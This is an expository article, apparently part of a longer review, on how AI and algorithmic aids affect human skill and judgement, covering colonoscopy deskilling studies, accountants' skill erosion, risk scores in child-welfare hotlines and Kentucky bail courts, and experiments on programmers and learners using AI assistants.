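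Sánchez suggests that physicians list the possible diseases before they consult a language model for a diagnosis, but acknowledges that nobody has evaluated how this affects their diagnoses. It might protect physicians who receive wrong advice, as those in Qazi's trial did, but it could be a disadvantage when the model is right and the physician's first idea is wrong. If Goh's physicians did badly because they stuck to their first ideas, listing diseases beforehand could have made them even less willing to change their minds. A hospital could find out whether its own doctors more often accept wrong advice or reject correct advice by recording their diagnoses before and after they see the model's answer and comparing both with the patient's eventual diagnosis.

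## Loss of skill in colonoscopy and accounting

The mammography trials measured how well doctors work with an AI system, not how well they would later work without it. Researchers can study performance without AI in colonoscopy, because some clinics that adopted AI kept doing part of their examinations without it, but the results so far disagree. The clearest account of a lost skill concerns accountants at one company, who had entirely stopped doing one of their tasks by hand.

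### How doctors and computers find polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects the lining as she withdraws the tube. She looks for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, a common kind that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of her examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. International guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%, and patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

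An AI system for colonoscopy analyses the camera's video in real time and draws a box on the screen around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. She still has to look behind the folds of the bowel and bring the whole lining into view, because the system can mark only what the camera shows.

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, cites a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they did not. Results in ordinary practice are less consistent. When Zhou's hospital at Stanford tried an AI system for three months, the rates were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the hospital did not keep the system.

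### The fall in detection at four Polish centres

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The system then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared examinations in the three months before AI was introduced with examinations on days without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the change to give doctors time to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for almost 28 years on average.

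In colonoscopies done without AI, the endoscopists found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). The endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a moderate fall in detection.

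The trial randomly assigned days with and without AI, but it could not randomize the before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could have affected the result. For example, the share of men among the patients rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have raised detection because men have more adenomas. The patients' median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered it. The researchers could adjust for both changes, but for more than a third of the patients they did not know the reason for the examination.

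The centres also did more of these examinations in the second period: 1,382, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. This was mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take patients off their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that busier doctors may have been tired or short of time. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations, and some of the extra ones presumably replaced screening examinations. If so, the doctors' total workload rose by less than the diagnostic count did.

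The study has no record of how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera. A doctor who hurries sees less of the lining, so without those times it's unclear whether the doctors had become worse at spotting polyps or were just working faster.

The decline also varied by doctor and centre. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which accounts for about two thirds of the total fall. The 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be due to chance. Detection fell by 12.1 percentage points at the centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%) and by less than one point at the centre with the lowest (21.7%). Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors with low rates had less skill to lose, but acknowledge that the best centres may have had an unusually good autumn and then returned to normal.

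The detection rate on days with AI is a further reason for doubt. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% before the centres had AI, though this difference could also be due to chance. If AI had helped as much as it usually does in trials and nothing else had changed, the rate should have been well above 28.4%. Perhaps something about the patients or the schedule lowered detection on all days, or perhaps doctors searched less carefully even when the AI was on.

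If Budzyń and colleagues had looked only at the months after AI was introduced, it would have seemed to raise detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. They suspect that other trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing AI-assisted work with unaided work that AI had already made worse. Zhou replies that this is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial's comparison group had used AI before.

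### Three Norwegian clinics after AI was gone

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the study, and the other seven between 100 and 1,000. Yuichi Mori worked on both this study and the Polish one, so the two results don't come from opposing research groups.

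| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma of any size | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, by the doctor's estimate |
| AI system | ENDO-AID | GI Genius |
| AI during the final measurement | Still in use on other days | Withdrawn |
| Detection without AI, before and after | 28.4%, then 22.4% | Experienced: 28.3%, then 27.2%; inexperienced: 31.9%, then 36.3% |
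| Odds ratio (95% interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | Experienced: 0.93 (0.76–1.12); inexperienced: 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

Neither Norwegian group changed significantly after losing the AI. For the inexperienced doctors, the odds ratio was 1.03 after adjusting for who did each examination, which is almost no change. Their average rate rose by more than four percentage points, but this overstates any improvement because the three doctors with the lowest rates at the start did only 56 examinations between them in the last phase, so the better doctors counted for more in the average.

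The results from the two countries differ, but the intervals for experienced doctors both include an odds ratio of 0.8, which would mean a fall of about four percentage points. If the true effect were the same in both countries, chance would produce a gap this large between the estimates about 7% of the time. The Norwegian study makes a large lasting loss unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a fall of up to about five points among experienced doctors.

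The two studies also measured different things. Pedersen and colleagues counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so they could have missed a decline in finding the smallest ones, which matter least because they rarely become cancerous. A decline limited to these polyps would fit the Polish finding that the number of advanced adenomas did not change.

Pedersen and colleagues think the timing matters more. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and may have grown used to waiting for a box to appear. In Norway the AI had been removed, so any such habit had time to fade. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have paid the AI too little attention to form the habit, since their detection did not improve while it was on and some doctors found its sound signal disturbing.

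The AI raised the inexperienced doctors' detection rate from 31.9% to 39.5%, but the gain vanished when the AI was withdrawn. They evidently had not learned to find the extra polyps by themselves. On average, about 17 months passed between their first-phase and last-phase examinations. Ordinary learning over that time could have hidden some deskilling, and no group worked without AI throughout to show how much they would otherwise have improved.

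A third study casts doubt on the idea that detection falls whenever doctors alternate between working with and without AI. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, compared 4,712 examinations at a single centre that had installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, detection did not decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% got better at working unaided, and the rest showed no significant change. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) gives the number of doctors as 53, far more than in either of the other studies.

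This study has the same weakness as the Norwegian one, since three years is long enough for ordinary learning to make up for a loss. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system. Budzyń and colleagues now say their own work generates hypotheses, which they want randomised trials to test. Sánchez also calls the Polish result an early signal.

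### Doctors who learned with AI

Experienced doctors learned to find polyps before AI arrived. A trainee who has always had AI mark possible polyps on the screen might never learn, which would be never-skilling rather than deskilling. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*. They compared the first 1,000 colonoscopies that each of six Polish doctors did independently and without AI. Three of the doctors had trained with AI and three without it, and all six had already done at least 500 supervised colonoscopies.

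The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. They also found sessile lesions, which are flat and easily overlooked, more often (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They seem to have spent about a minute longer inspecting the bowel, although the inspection time was missing for 38% of the examinations.

The five-point difference in adenoma detection may reflect which doctors were in each group rather than how they trained. It is too large to be chance if one treats the 6,000 patients' examinations as separate tests, but only six doctors were trained, three in each group, and nobody assigned them at random. Detection rates also vary widely between doctors. Before they had any AI, the inexperienced doctors in Norway had rates between 22% and 46%.

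Such a system could still plausibly teach. It marks a polyp the trainee had not noticed with a box on the screen while she can still study it, whereas participants in the laboratory experiment with gauges never learned which faults they had missed. The Norwegian doctors had the same opportunity and did not keep their gain, but they already had some experience, and most used the AI for only about 100 examinations.

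### Where doctors look

AI could weaken unaided detection by changing how doctors search. In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tracked the eyes of 21 people as they watched 29 colonoscopy videos with and without AI. The system found polyps faster than the participants did, but it didn't speed up their reactions. With the AI on, the participants' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen, and they more often mistook normal tissue for a polyp.

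Shorter eye movements could be harmful, because polyps often appear near the edge of the picture. *Eye tracking technology in endoscopy*, a review of 19 studies, associates looking more towards the edges with higher detection. *Peripheral gaze guidance improves adenoma detection rate*, a trial report published by the American Gastroenterological Association, suggests that the link is causal. When a screen-mounted eye tracker guided doctors to look at the outer parts of the picture, they found adenomas in 53.3% of patients instead of 39.2%, without taking significantly longer.

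Troya and colleagues measured people only while they were using the AI or when they had not yet used it in that session, and not after months of use. Their results show how a bad habit could start, but not that it continues once the AI is removed. If it does continue, that would explain how doctors with decades of experience could get worse within three months. Osmani doubts that a real loss of skill could happen so fast and suggests that the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Either would count as deskilling if AI caused it, but a changed habit should be much quicker to correct than a loss of skill.

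### Accountants without their software

Endoscopists who use AI still steer the camera and look at the same picture as before, but accountants can hand over a whole task to software. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied a company whose accountants had relied on automated software for years. When the company replaced it with a less automated program, the accountants found that they could no longer carry out one of their accounting processes, and neither could anyone else in the organisation.

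The team's earlier paper, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), appears to describe the same case. Managers at an IT service firm stopped using a program that handled the accounts for fixed assets, such as machines and buildings, which a company keeps for years. An accountant spreads the cost of each asset over its useful life. A machine that costs €12,000 and should last five years might appear as an expense of €2,400 a year. If the company sells it after three years for €6,000, the accountant has to know that €4,800 of its value is still on the books and record a gain of €1,200. Software can do this for thousands of assets, and someone who sees only the totals may forget, or never learn, how the software calculated them.

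Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe the loss as a circle. The software works well, so the accountants rely on it more. They and their organisation become complacent, and the organisation sees no reason to spend time on a task that the software seems to handle. The accountants then become less attentive: they lose track of what the software is doing, stop keeping up their own knowledge, and no longer examine the software's results critically. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things." As their skill declines, the accountants become more dependent on the software, and the circle repeats.

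This circle continues as long as the software runs. The accounts still come out on time, so the staff and their managers may not notice that anyone has lost a skill. An employer who judged these accountants by their output would have thought them competent until the software was gone.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues checked their model with professional accountants, who could say whether it matched their experience. But the model is based on one company, and nobody had tested the staff before they began to rely on the software. The researchers also use "skill erosion" for both losing knowledge and failing to develop it, so we cannot tell how many of the accountants had forgotten the process and how many had never learned it. Still, the main finding is hard to attribute to other causes. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients might account for the six-point fall in detection in colonoscopy,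 but similar changes would not explain why a whole organisation could not do a routine task.

### Does it matter if the aid is always there?

Losing some skills does no harm. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues give the examples of handwriting after the arrival of typing and manual gear-changing in cars with automatic transmissions. Maintaining an obsolete skill takes time that people could spend learning something more useful. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who lets AI do some of the work of spotting growths can concentrate on bringing the whole lining into view and deciding which growths matter.

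The trial results can support this argument. Suppose AI raises detection by *g* percentage points when it is on, and that relying on it lowers detection by *l* points when it is off. If it is off for a share *u* of examinations, patients as a whole still benefit as long as

*u* < *g*/(*g* + *l*).

If AI raises the detection rate by 8 percentage points when it is on, as in the 44 trials, and loss of skill lowers the rate by 6 points when it is switched off, as in Poland, the AI could be off for 57% of examinations before it did more harm than good. If it were off for only one examination in 100, the loss of skill would lower the average detection rate by 0.06 points, far less than the gain.

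But the gain may be smaller than 8 points. If Budzyń and colleagues are right that doctors in the comparison groups had already become 6 points worse, AI improves on the original standard by only 2 points, and the limit falls to 25%. In the Polish centres, detection with AI was no higher than before. The argument that lost skill doesn't matter depends on the aid being clearly better than the person used to be, and a hospital should check this in its own patients.

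The aid may also become unavailable. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist at the University of Hertfordshire, mentions cyber-attacks and hospital IT failures as possible causes. An outage does more harm when the work can't wait. A clinic can postpone most colonoscopies for a few days, but a pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft at once. The loss can also be permanent, as it was for the accountants, whose managers decided to replace their software. Employees seldom have a say in such decisions.

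Like mammography systems, a colonoscopy aid can become less accurate without breaking down, for example when a clinic starts to see different patients. Pedersen and colleagues note that people with inflammatory bowel disease may have abnormal tissue that their system had not learned to recognise. Doctors who have stopped searching for themselves are unlikely to notice that the system is missing more polyps than it used to. This is a good reason to make sure that some doctors can work unaided, but not necessarily all of them, since a few skilled doctors could test the system regularly on recorded examinations.

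The need for supervision is a stronger reason. A person employed to catch the aid's mistakes needs the skill when the aid is wrong, even if the aid is on all day. A doctor's lost ability to find polyps does little harm when the AI marks them, but a polyp that neither can find stays in the patient. The studies so far can't show how often this happens, because they count all detections together. Researchers would have to record how many polyps doctors find that the AI has not marked, and whether that number falls over the years. If an employer decides that an aid is good enough to work without supervision, the skill might be obsolete, but it makes little sense to let the skill decline while still relying on the person to catch mistakes.

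Van de Sande and colleagues recommend measuring doctors' performance with and without AI separately, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off to preserve skill. Separate measurement would reveal the kind of loss that stayed hidden at the accountants' company. The case for practice is less clear, because the Polish doctors worked without AI in 47% of their examinations after its introduction, far more than any likely training schedule would provide, and their detection still fell. If AI caused that fall, the doctors probably needed to search differently rather than spend more days without it, and guiding their eyes towards the edges of the screen might help more. For accountants who never do the task by hand, even one manual exercise a year would at least show their employer what they can no longer do.

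## Risk scores in child welfare and criminal courts

Many officials who decide whether to investigate a family or keep a defendant in jail now use a risk score, a number or label that ranks a case by how likely some bad outcome is, such as a child's removal from home or a defendant's failure to appear in court. Officials who make these decisions often never learn whether they were right, unlike a doctor who can send a removed polyp to a laboratory and soon learn what it was.

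### What a score tells an official

Kentucky's courts used a risk score from 2011 to 2013. A court employee answered yes-or-no questions about each defendant, such as whether he had missed a court date before, and added up the points. Totals of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The judge heard only the risk level, over the telephone, and decided within a few minutes.

A risk score ranks people but doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) therefore separates the prediction from the recommendation based on it. In June 2011, Kentucky's legislature recommended that judges release defendants who scored below 14 without money bail, which is money a defendant must put up to leave jail before trial. The recommendation covered 90% of cases, but judges had been releasing only 32% of defendants without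 money bail. A cut-off of 4 would have roughly matched what they were already doing. A judge who overrules such a recommendation may accept the prediction but want to take fewer risks than the legislature.

Officials are also supposed to add what the tool doesn't know. In child welfare, this includes what the caller said about the family.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

When someone reports possible abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether to send a social worker to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has helped with this decision. It estimates how likely each child is to be placed outside the home and how likely another report is, converts these estimates to scores from 1 to 20, and displays the highest score for any child in the case. If a child's placement score is 18 or more, the program labels the case a mandatory investigation,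 but the worker can still close it with a supervisor's approval.

The county later discovered that the program had been calculating some scores from wrong data, mainly because database queries returned zeros in place of other values. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but some were far off. The fault gave researchers a rare opportunity to study how workers responded to false scores, since showing them such scores on purpose would have been unethical. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out what the program should have displayed and compared this with what the workers did. The final data covered 11,802 calls and excluded those that the law required the county to investigate.

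The program did influence which calls the workers investigated. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it was introduced, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for. But among cases whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

The workers could partly tell correct labels from mistaken ones, even though they had to go to a supervisor to overrule one. They investigated 66% of all cases that the program labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those it had labelled by mistake. They therefore overruled 43% of the mistaken labels and must have overruled fewer than 34% of the correct ones. Investigating the 57% was not necessarily wrong, since a family with a correct score of 16 may well need a visit.

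The workers did better when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the others. The investigations supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families they visited in that range. When the displayed score was too high, the workers' decisions changed noticeably only at the top of the scale.

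Workers could have produced much the same pattern without noticing any errors if they never looked at the score and judged each call from the family's records, which contained the facts that the program had missed. They investigated families whose correct score was in the mandatory group about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points too low. If the displayed score made so little difference, the label can't be the whole reason that investigations of such families rose from 58% to 71%. Perhaps working with the program also made the staff consult the records more.

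De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to those records was a main reason for the good result. The workers could open the same database that the program drew on and see the correct entries. They had also learned to make these decisions before the program existed. Staff who started later might not have learned to read the records as well, a problem called never-skilling, but the study could not test them. The program did not explain its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the false zeros, or it might have led workers to think they didn't need to open the records.

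A similar accident happened in Maryland's courts, where people miscalculated the sentences that official guidelines recommended. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) found that these errors changed the sentences judges gave. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, the judges were more likely to follow a recommendation that was too low for a violent offence, and tended to discount those that were too high. Like the call workers, the judges had some ability to catch errors, but they caught a different kind.

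### How often Kentucky's judges departed from the recommendation

Many reformers hoped that risk scores would reduce jail populations without increasing crime. Albright cites an estimate by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut the number of people in jail by 42% at the same crime rate. Such estimates assume that judges follow the algorithm's recommendations, but Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), complained that there was virtually no evidence of what happened when judges were free to ignore them.

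Judges in Kentucky often departed from the recommendations of a pretrial risk assessment. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released before trial would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendation, but it rose by four, from 63% to 67%.

Albright found a larger effect in about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. After the recommendation took effect, the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%. Judges therefore still required money from more than half of the defendants for whom the state recommended against it. The two results are compatible because many defendants who have to pay for their release manage to do so, and dropping the requirement saves them the payment without increasing the number released.

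The Intercept (2020) reports that release without bail first rose by 13 percentage points, but that more than half of the increase had disappeared by early 2016. Judges gradually returned to their own habits. From 2017, according to *Are Algorithms Increasing Bias?*, the state released some low-risk defendants without asking a judge.

The judges' behaviour may not have been algorithm aversion, which is the reluctance to use a machine's forecasts after seeing it make mistakes. They may never have compared the tool's accuracy with their own, and they had another reason to be cautious.

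### Blame and the decision to overrule

If a judge releases a man who then commits a serious crime, everyone can see the mistake. If she keeps a harmless man in jail, nobody can prove that he would have behaved well. Albright builds a model of bail decisions on this difference. Let *m* be the chance that a defendant released without money bail is rearrested or misses court, and *j* the chance that he stays in jail if the judge demands money. The judge demands money when

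*m* × (cost to her of a visible mistake) > *j* × (cost to her of jailing someone).

Suppose *m* is 20%, *j* is 50%, and a visible mistake is three times as bad for the judge as jailing someone. The left side is 0.6 and the right side is 0.5, so she requires money bail. If a recommendation to release lets her share the blame with the legislature, a visible mistake may be only twice as bad for her. The left side then falls to 0.4, and she releases the defendant even though her opinion of him has not changed.

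Kentucky provides a test of this idea because judges could already hear the risk labels before June 2011. If recommendations only passed on information, the one introduced that month should have made little difference. To isolate its effect, Albright compared defendants who scored 13 with those who scored 14. The two groups were almost equally risky, but from June 2011 only a score of 13 came with a recommendation to release. The gap between their rates of release without money bail grew from 6.5 percentage points before the change to 12.7 after it. That 6.2-point increase is large, given that only 16% of defendants who scored 14 were released without money bail. Judges had not always asked for the labels before the new law made them part of every call. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases.

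A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. Release without money bail rose by about 15 percentage points among people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors, even though the label "low risk" could have given judges almost no new information about them.

These results make it unlikely that the recommendation influenced judges only by informing them, but they don't establish that judges followed it to avoid blame. The recommendation was part of a state law, so some judges may have followed it out of respect for the legislature. Judges also had to give a reason for overruling it, though a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

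Albright's other evidence for blame is partly anecdotal. A district attorney in Milwaukee faced calls for his removal after a man released on low bail committed a lethal crime, and critics pointed out that the bail did not fit the man's risk assessment. In New York, judges said in court that they were releasing people only because the law required it. Albright also cites Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), who found that judges became harsher after an unrelated local defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The arrest had no bearing on the person in front of them, but it may have reminded them of the consequences of a visible mistake. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and concluded that they used the scores strategically to deal with competing pressures from other institutions.

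If blame has this effect, it should also influence which errors an official catches. A judge who releases someone can point to a recommendation to release if she is criticized, but releasing someone with a high score exposes her to blame, even if she has good reason to think the score is wrong. Call workers face similar pressure, because harm to a child after they close a case is far more visible than a needless visit. This may help explain why the Allegheny workers corrected scores that were too low more readily than scores that were too high.

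### Departures by race

In slides on the Kentucky research, Albright reports that Kentucky judges overruled recommendations to release more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe an earlier version of this work, from 2019, which found that the racial gap in detention widened after the tool became mandatory. The gap widened partly because judges overruled the recommendations unequally, and partly because judges in whiter counties followed them more.

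The county effect can widen the gap even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. For example, judges in two counties with 1,000 defendants each might release 30% without money bail. One county has 900 white defendants and 100 Black defendants, and the other has 500 of each. If only the judges in the whiter county respond to the recommendation and raise their rate to 60%, then 49% of white defendants across both counties are released without money bail, compared with 35% of Black defendants. Training judges not to discriminate would not reduce this part of the gap. The state would have to get the other county's judges to use the recommendation too.

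The Allegheny study found no such pattern. After the tool was introduced, the share of calls investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children, and workers were no less likely to follow the mandatory label for families in richer neighbourhoods. A recommendation that leaves room for discretion can widen disparities, but doesn't always.

### Selective adherence

People who depart from advice more often for one group than another may be showing selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits what they already believe. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for this in experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. Participants were no more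 likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, which is evidence against a general bias towards automation.

In the next experiment, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and again it made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human. When the researchers repeated the experiment with civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They suggest that the civil servants were wary because of a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities' use of an algorithm led to discrimination in childcare benefits.

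These experiments tested whether people prefer an algorithm to a human adviser, a narrower question than whether they follow an aid when it is wrong. Someone who follows both algorithms and human advisers too readily would show no automation bias by this measure. The result is still evidence against the idea that officials give advice extra weight because it is labelled as coming from an algorithm.

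In 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen studied selective use of risk scores by asking people recruited online to predict defendants' behaviour, with or without a score. People who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the score alone. The score also led them to raise their risk estimates more for Black defendants and lower them more for white defendants. The participants were lay people with no responsibility for a real defendant, so the result shows how a bias could arise in court but not how strong it is there.

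Professionals can follow advice selectively even when no stereotype is involved. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, found that police officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their intuition, and that explaining the recommendations did not increase their trust. Such officers will reject some bad advice, but a fair aid won't correct their judgement if it is biased.

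### Judging decisions whose results nobody sees

None of this shows whether officials made better or worse decisions when they departed from the scores. Researchers in a mammography trial can eventually count most of the cancers that radiologists missed, but a court sees how a defendant behaves only if he is out of jail. Nobody can say whether the judge was right to detain the others, and researchers who leave them out are judging her on the easier part of her work. Child welfare has the same problem, because the county visits only the families its workers choose. Even when the outcome becomes known, it may take months, and the official will have made hundreds of other decisions by then.

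This one-sided feedback may also distort what officials learn. A judge who follows a lenient recommendation hears about the defendants who are rearrested, but not about the people she jailed needlessly in the past. Over the years, the advice could start to look worse to her than it is, which might be one reason Kentucky's judges came to follow it less often.

A randomised experiment avoids part of the problem. In Dane County, Wisconsin, Kosuke Imai and colleagues gave judges a score called the Public Safety Assessment in a random selection of cases. The assessment adds up points for nine risk factors and comes with a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) calls the study the first field experiment of its kind. The judges chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases a defendant on a promise to return.

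Because the groups were selected at random, about the same number of defendants in each would have behaved well on a signature bond. Call this unknown number *N*, and suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Without the score, judges give signature bonds to 750 people, of whom 600 behave well and 150 don't. With the score, they give them to 770, of whom 610 behave well and 160 don't. The number of people who faced cash bail needlessly is then *N* − 600 without the score and *N* − 610 with it, a difference of ten whatever *N* is. In this invented example, the score spares ten people unnecessary cash bail but leads to ten more mistaken releases. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs the two.

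The later analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compared the experiment's groups and found that the score did not improve the judges' decisions about cash bail. The researchers also estimated how the score would have done by itself, and concluded that it would have done worse than the judges. That is harder to estimate, because the algorithm decided no cases alone in the experiment. The experiment covered only one county and one tool, so it can't settle the question for others. Still, Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions.

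Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied courts that assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the behaviour of people released by lenient judges helped them estimate how those held by stricter judges would have behaved. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when overruling it, and most of these decisions were no better than chance. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. These judges seemed more likely to use relevant information that the algorithm lacked and less likely to overreact to dramatic events. A court could gain by letting only such judges overrule the score, but it would need the same kind of statistical analysis to identify them, since judges can't tell from the cases they remember whether they do better than the algorithm.

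## Programmers and lawyers who use generative AI

A programmer who asks an AI assistant for code can run it and often see within seconds whether it works, whereas a judge may never learn whether she was right to keep a defendant in jail. Running the code reveals many mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the programmer understands the code well enough to find the errors that the test run missed. Several recent experiments measured what people learn when an assistant does part of the work. Companies have also begun to use agents, which write and run code in many steps and ask a person to approve some of them.

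### Learning a new tool with an assistant

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 people who wrote Python code at least once a week but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The researchers randomly gave half of them an AI assistant in a chat window. It ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and could see the participant's code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone could search the web.

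Participants had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that printed every passing second while other parts of the program ran, and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. The researchers asked them to work as fast as possible but told them that a quiz would follow. Everyone took the quiz without AI, straight after the tasks. Its 14 questions covered finding errors, reading code and understanding Trio's concepts.

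The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. If the assistant made no difference, a gap this large would appear in only about one trial in 100. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17.) The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Participants without AI had more practice at this because they typically ran into three errors during the tasks, while AI users typically ran into one. Many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio, and people had to learn how it worked to fix them.

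The AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. The trial's design also affected the result. In a pilot with 20 people, AI had saved a significant amount of time, partly because people without it struggled with basic Python syntax. The researchers added syntax hints to the main trial, which removed one advantage of having an assistant. All 26 AI users completed the second task, but four people without AI ran out of time.

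Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups by how they had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
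| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three groups averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the other three about 69%, slightly above the people who had no AI. That last comparison is between the better half of the AI users and everyone who had no AI, including the weakest learners, so it doesn't show that an assistant does no harm if people ask it for explanations. People also chose how to use the assistant. Those who kept asking it to fix their code were the slowest and scored lowest, perhaps because they had understood least to begin with. Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the trial that these patterns of use don't establish what caused the scores.

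Making people retype the assistant's code would probably not help. Participants who did this took longer than those who pasted the code, but did no better on the quiz.

Shen did this work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, and Tamkin works for the company. Anthropic had little commercial reason to want this result, so the connection is less worrying than if the trial had favoured AI. Anthropic's summary describes the participants, who were new to Trio, as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. The trial therefore suggests that never-skilling can also affect experienced people who take up a new tool.

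The quiz came too soon after the tasks to show whether the gap lasts. A programmer who needed Trio for her job might learn it over the following weeks, or keep asking the assistant and never learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, because agents require even less of the user.

### Solving less and giving up sooner

The programmers knew a quiz was coming, which gave them a reason to persevere. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) took the assistant away without warning. They recruited Americans online for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. Some participants worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and others worked alone. The researchers had given GPT-5 the solutions to the fraction problems, so a participant could type "answer?" and get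 the correct one. Everyone then got three more problems to do without AI and could skip any of them.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved without AI: AI group, others | Skipped without AI: AI group, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57%, 74% | 20%, 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71%, 77% | 10%, 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% | 8%, 1% |

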